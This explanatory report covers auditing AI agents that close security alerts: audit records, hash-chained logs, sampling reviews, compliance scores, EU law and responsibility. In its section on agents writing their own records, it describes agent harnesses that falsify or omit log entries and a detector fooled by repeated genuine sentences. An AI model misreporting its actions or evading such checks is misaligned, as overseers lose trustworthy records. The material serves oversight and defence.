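| Inputs | Copies of both sign-in log entries |
| Versions | Travel rule 12; agent model, build of 2 October; agent instructions 31; VPN address list of 12 October |
| Search 1 | Is the Warsaw address on the VPN list? One record: company exit point |
| Search 2 | Earlier sign-ins by this user from that address, 90 days: 14 records |
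| Search 3 | New forwarding rules or mass downloads since 09:42: no records; log complete to 09:58 |
| Search 4 | Was this the user's own laptop? Failed: device service timed out |
| Score and threshold | Attack probability 0.00004; close below 0.0001 |
| Reason | The address is a company VPN exit that this user often uses (searches 1 and 2) |
| Action | Closed the alert; no other action |
| Human changes | None at closing. Later entry 51,020: R. Novak reviewed the case in a random sample, agreed, and noted that nobody had repeated search 4 |

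Search 3 found no suspicious activity in a complete log, while search 4 produced nothing because it never ran. AIDA's Investigation Ledger makes the same distinction. If the SOC had stored only the stated reason, a reviewer couldn't tell that nobody had checked the laptop. The missing check matters because a thief who connected through the company VPN would have produced the same results for searches 1 and 2.

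The audit record includes the version of the VPN list because an outdated list can cause an alert to be wrongly closed as easily as a bad model can. The record must also include the threshold, since a score of 0.00004 means little to a reviewer who doesn't know that day's threshold.

### Making changes detectable

Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. Corrections are added as new entries, as Novak's note was, so the original stays visible. But an intruder with administrator powers can often bypass this restriction, so many designs also use a hash chain.

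A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging AI agents' actions, writes this as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Suppose someone later edits entry 48,213 so that search 4 appears to have succeeded. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the forger recalculates that hash, entry 48,214 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, checking software recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break.

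A forger who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the forged chain will pass the check. A plain hash chain also can't reveal that someone has deleted the most recent entries. The chain check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, accepts an empty log. Regularly copying the latest hash to storage the forger can't reach can expose both kinds of tampering. If a SOC does this every ten minutes, a forger can rewrite undetected only the entries added since the last copy.

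Privacy rules may require an organisation to delete personal data, which would normally break the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the data, so the system can erase the data and leave the chain intact. After the data is erased, a reviewer can still confirm that the system closed an alert but can no longer judge whether it should have. The SOC therefore needs to keep the evidence for at least as long as an intrusion might go undetected.

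### Why the agent must not write its own record

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is written, so if an agent runs five searches and logs four, the chain will still verify. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for this reason.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls and usually also writes the log. They then added a hash chain to one coding agent's harness and made the harness falsify its log. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

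A log can also be incomplete without bad intent. When a reply from the model behind SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, contained several action requests at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one test, this or a similar gap affected 19 of 28 runs, though each log looked complete.

Careful reading didn't reliably reveal which logs had been altered. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked three language models and a human panel whether anyone had altered them. The panel, by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones. The model that best distinguished between the two flagged 49% and 5%, respectively.

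Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers placed a separate logger between the harness and the model, and another where the agent started programs and changed files. Software looked for anything that appeared in only one record. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. An attacker who knew the rules could still fool the first version by repeating a genuine sentence from the log, and all 35 such attempts succeeded until the researchers changed the rule.

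These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rate may not carry over to SOC agents. The principle should carry over, and a SOC already has much of what it needs to apply it. A SIEM can log searches itself, and the login service records which accounts it locks. Comparing these logs nightly with the agent's report would reveal a missing search or an unreported lockout, provided the agent can't edit either log.

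### Why running the agent again may not help

A reviewer who reruns the agent on the March alert may get a different verdict, even if nothing was wrong the first time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a different first search can lead to a different investigation. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model. The data change too, as late log entries arrive and old ones expire, and an address that looked harmless in March may have a bad reputation by June. Sophos's triage system AACT is especially sensitive to timing because its scores depend on analysts' recent decisions.

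The record should contain the search results as well as the search terms. Dai and colleagues say that their agents' runs vary but that others can repeat their analysis from the stored material. Some steps, such as comparing the stored score with the stored threshold, are exactly repeatable, so software can recheck them for every alert.

Replay is more useful as a test of stability. Suppose a reviewer runs the same model on the stored search results 20 times, and it closes the alert 12 times and escalates it eight times. The original closure was then close to a coin toss, regardless of the confidence the agent stated. Twenty closures would suggest that the verdict is stable, but they wouldn't show that it is correct or that the agent closed the alert for the same reasons in March.

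### Checking a claim about every decision

Managers and customers often want assurance about thousands of decisions, such as a promise that a person approves every server shutdown. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a promise until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

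The shutdown promise might become: "Every production server that the agent stopped in March had prior approval, naming that server, from an analyst and the server's owner under version 3 of the shutdown policy." An auditor would compare the approval service's log with the servers' own records of when they stopped. If the approval log is complete, a single unapproved shutdown by the agent contradicts the claim. Confirming the claim is much harder because the auditor needs evidence that the records include every shutdown and that each had approval. If the auditor can neither contradict nor confirm the claim, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

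Zhao illustrates this with an invented agent that emails documents for a firm. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, but the firm's authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The email breaks the policy, because the policy requires an approval from that server and the server's log for the period is complete. For another email, the firm lost the relevant hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. Whether that email broke the policy is undecidable, because an approval may have existed, and the lost log is a separate fault.

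The argument about completeness has a simple proof. Suppose the agent could have stopped one more server without approval and without changing any record the auditor reads. The records would look the same whether or not it did, so no rule could reliably confirm from them that the agent stopped no server without approval. Zhao hasn't tried the method on a real audit, and it doesn't assess whether the policy is good.

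### Auditing closed alerts by sampling

Even good records don't show how many of the alerts the system closes were real attacks. A million closed alerts are too many to reinvestigate, but operators can check a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the number of missed attacks.

Suppose a share p of the closed alerts are missed attacks. The chance that n randomly chosen closures contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if n reviews find no missed attack, the SOC can be 95% confident that the miss share is below 3/n. At $30 per review:

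| Reviews without a miss | Upper limit on the miss share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $9,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $90,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $900,000 |

One missed attack in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n. At 100 reviews a week, 30,000 reviews would take nearly six years, and the result would mix many versions of the system.

Even a miss share of 1 in 10,000 may prove very little. At the supercomputing centre, successful attacks produced about 0.01% of alerts, so a system that closed every alert unread would have about that miss share. AIDA's error rates implied a miss share of about 1 in 300,000 at that base rate, and confirming this by random sampling would take around 900,000 reviews.

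The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every missed attack. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts caught 54% of the planted misses when they saw the agent's verdict and 83% when they didn't. If those rates applied here, the number of reviews would rise from 30,000 to about 56,000 with the verdict shown and 36,000 with it hidden. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided is therefore worthwhile.

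A SOC with a limited budget can concentrate on the alerts where a miss would do the most harm. Suppose it closes 1,000,000 alerts a year, 10,000 of them about administrator accounts, and can review 3,000. An evenly spread sample would include only about 30 administrator alerts, which could put an upper bound of 10% on their miss share. Using all 3,000 reviews on administrator alerts could lower that bound to 0.1%, but the SOC would learn nothing about the rest. A reasonable compromise is to review some alerts of every type, as Sophos did, and more of the dangerous ones. The SOC then has to weight the results by the number of closures of each type.

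A SOC can estimate recall with less work by staging attacks. If it stages 60 independent attacks and the system escalates all of them, the same formula gives an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate for attacks of that kind. Real attacks may be harder to detect than staged ones, so the SOC still needs the random sample to find missed attacks that its testers didn't think to stage.

### What a perfect compliance score proves

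Some developers measure accountability with a score instead. *The Agentic AI Framework (AAIF)* (Adabara, Sadiq and colleagues, 2026) adds a policy engine to an intrusion detector. The engine checks the detector's label for a network flow against written rules. One sample rule sends predictions with less than 85% confidence to a person. If a prediction breaks a rule, the engine replaces it with a corrective action. It then logs the time, a hash of the input, the decision, the rule and a compliance score.

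The models were trained on CICIDS2017 traffic up to Thursday morning and tested on Friday's traffic. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each type of traffic, weighted by how common that type is.

| System | Weighted F1 | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.471 | 0.948 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.437 | 0.982 |
| Neural network | 0.483 | 0.993 |
| Same neural network with the policy engine | 0.483 | 1.000 |

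The compliance rate is the number of decisions that satisfy the rules divided by the number the engine checked. Since the engine corrects every decision that breaks a rule, a score of 1.0 shows only that the software works as written. A detector that guessed at random would also score 1.0 with this engine attached. The test is still worth running because a lower score would reveal a programming fault.

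Compliance has little to do with detection. The support vector machine had a compliance rate of 98.2%, but it probably detected almost nothing. The dataset's files for Friday contain 703,245 flows, of which 414,322 are harmless. A model that labelled every flow harmless would have a weighted F1 of 0.4368, which is exactly what the paper reports for the support vector machine.

The low F1 scores are partly due to a hard test, since the main attacks on Friday were port scans and distributed floods, which didn't appear in the training data. The rule about low confidence would still have been a weak safeguard. The neural network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too confident. A model that is 95% confident but right 54% of the time will rarely trigger a rule that applies below 85%.

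Adabara and colleagues also report a false escalation rate of zero, which apparently means only that no escalation broke the policy. They say that most of the system's actions were blocks, but only 41% of Friday's flows were attacks, so the system must have blocked many harmless flows.

Another gap in their record is that it holds a hash of the input rather than the input itself. A reviewer can use the hash to confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but can't recover the input from it. Once the SOC deletes the original traffic, the reviewer can see the system's decision but not the traffic it was based on. A more convincing compliance test would have a separate team recalculate the score from records that the engine didn't write, and report it next to recall and the false-positive rate.

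### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The people who oversee them must be able to understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias (Article 14). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act and postponed these duties. According to Zhao, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I.

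Most SOC tools will probably fall outside the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's draft guidelines take the same view, according to another law firm, Cuatrecasas. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* gives an example of a component that does count, a system that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid's load and stability. A product sold for both purposes may not be excluded, because its intended use is not solely cybersecurity.

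The exemption has other limits. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) notes that the draft guidance treats cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope when it is part of a regulated product under Annex I. Under the amended Act, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that can disconnect machines in a hospital might meet that description despite recital 55, because a recital helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles. The employment heading could also apply if a company uses its SOC's scores of unusual behaviour to evaluate staff.

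Even a system within the Act's scope needs more than the Act's logging duty requires. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim. SP 800-61r3, the April 2025 incident-response guide from the US standards institute NIST, is closer to what an auditor needs. It recommends recording what investigators did and preserving the integrity and origin of those records, but it is voluntary.

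Incident-reporting laws put more immediate pressure on a SOC. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive for important sectors, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. A comparable US rule for critical infrastructure would require a report within 72 hours and notice of a ransom payment within 24. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House approval on 10 November 2026, so only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a similar forthcoming 72-hour limit for government contractors.

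The US infrastructure deadline would run from the time an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Automation makes that moment harder to identify. If an agent marks an alert as an attack on Friday night and nobody opens it until Monday, a regulator could argue that the clock started on Friday. The record should therefore show separately when the system classified the alert and when a person first saw it. On its new form, released on 9 November, CISA asks organisations to describe the attacker's behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The system could store those terms with each alert, which would make the report quicker to write.

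### Analyst, employer and supplier

Suppose the Warsaw sign-in came from a thief after all. Several people could have prevented the wrong closure, and the record helps to tell their failures apart:

| What the records show | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The company gave up the Warsaw address in September, but the VPN list still included it | The employer, which maintains the list |
| The supplier changed the model on 2 October without notice, and the new build ignores failed device checks | The supplier |
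| The company had set the agent to close alerts even when a search failed | The employer, specifically the manager who approved the setting |
| Novak saw the failed device check in the review and had the time and access to repeat it | The analyst, for the delay after the review |

The last row depends on working conditions. If the employer gave Novak 400 cases to review in an eight-hour shift, Novak had about 72 seconds for each and couldn't have repeated every failed search. An approval in the log proves that someone used Novak's account to press a button. As Zhao says of approvals in general, it doesn't show what the person understood. An employer that treats such approvals as transferring responsibility is using the analyst to avoid answering for its own staffing decision.

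It makes more sense to hold analysts responsible for what they could reasonably have noticed, and the employer for everything it chose: the tool, the thresholds, the number of reviewers and which actions the system may take alone. A named manager should approve each level of authority given to the system and be able to withdraw it. NIS2 similarly requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its security measures, and allows managers to be held liable if they fail to. Management still has this duty when the organisation buys a managed service.

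The supplier is responsible for things the employer can't see, such as a change to the model or a known weakness in it. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Since most SOC tools probably aren't high-risk, buyers will have to negotiate similar terms themselves. They should ask for notice before a model changes, the right to keep using the old version during a test period, and access to the supplier's records after an incident.

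Those records can be valuable evidence because the employer can't alter them. When Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, every one matched their own log exactly. A SOC can make the same comparison only if its contract gives it access and the supplier hasn't deleted the copies.

Finding that a closure broke the company's policy does not establish who is legally liable for the damage. Liability depends on the contract, the national law and what each party could have foreseen. An organisation that assigns these roles before an incident will at least know whose records to ask for.
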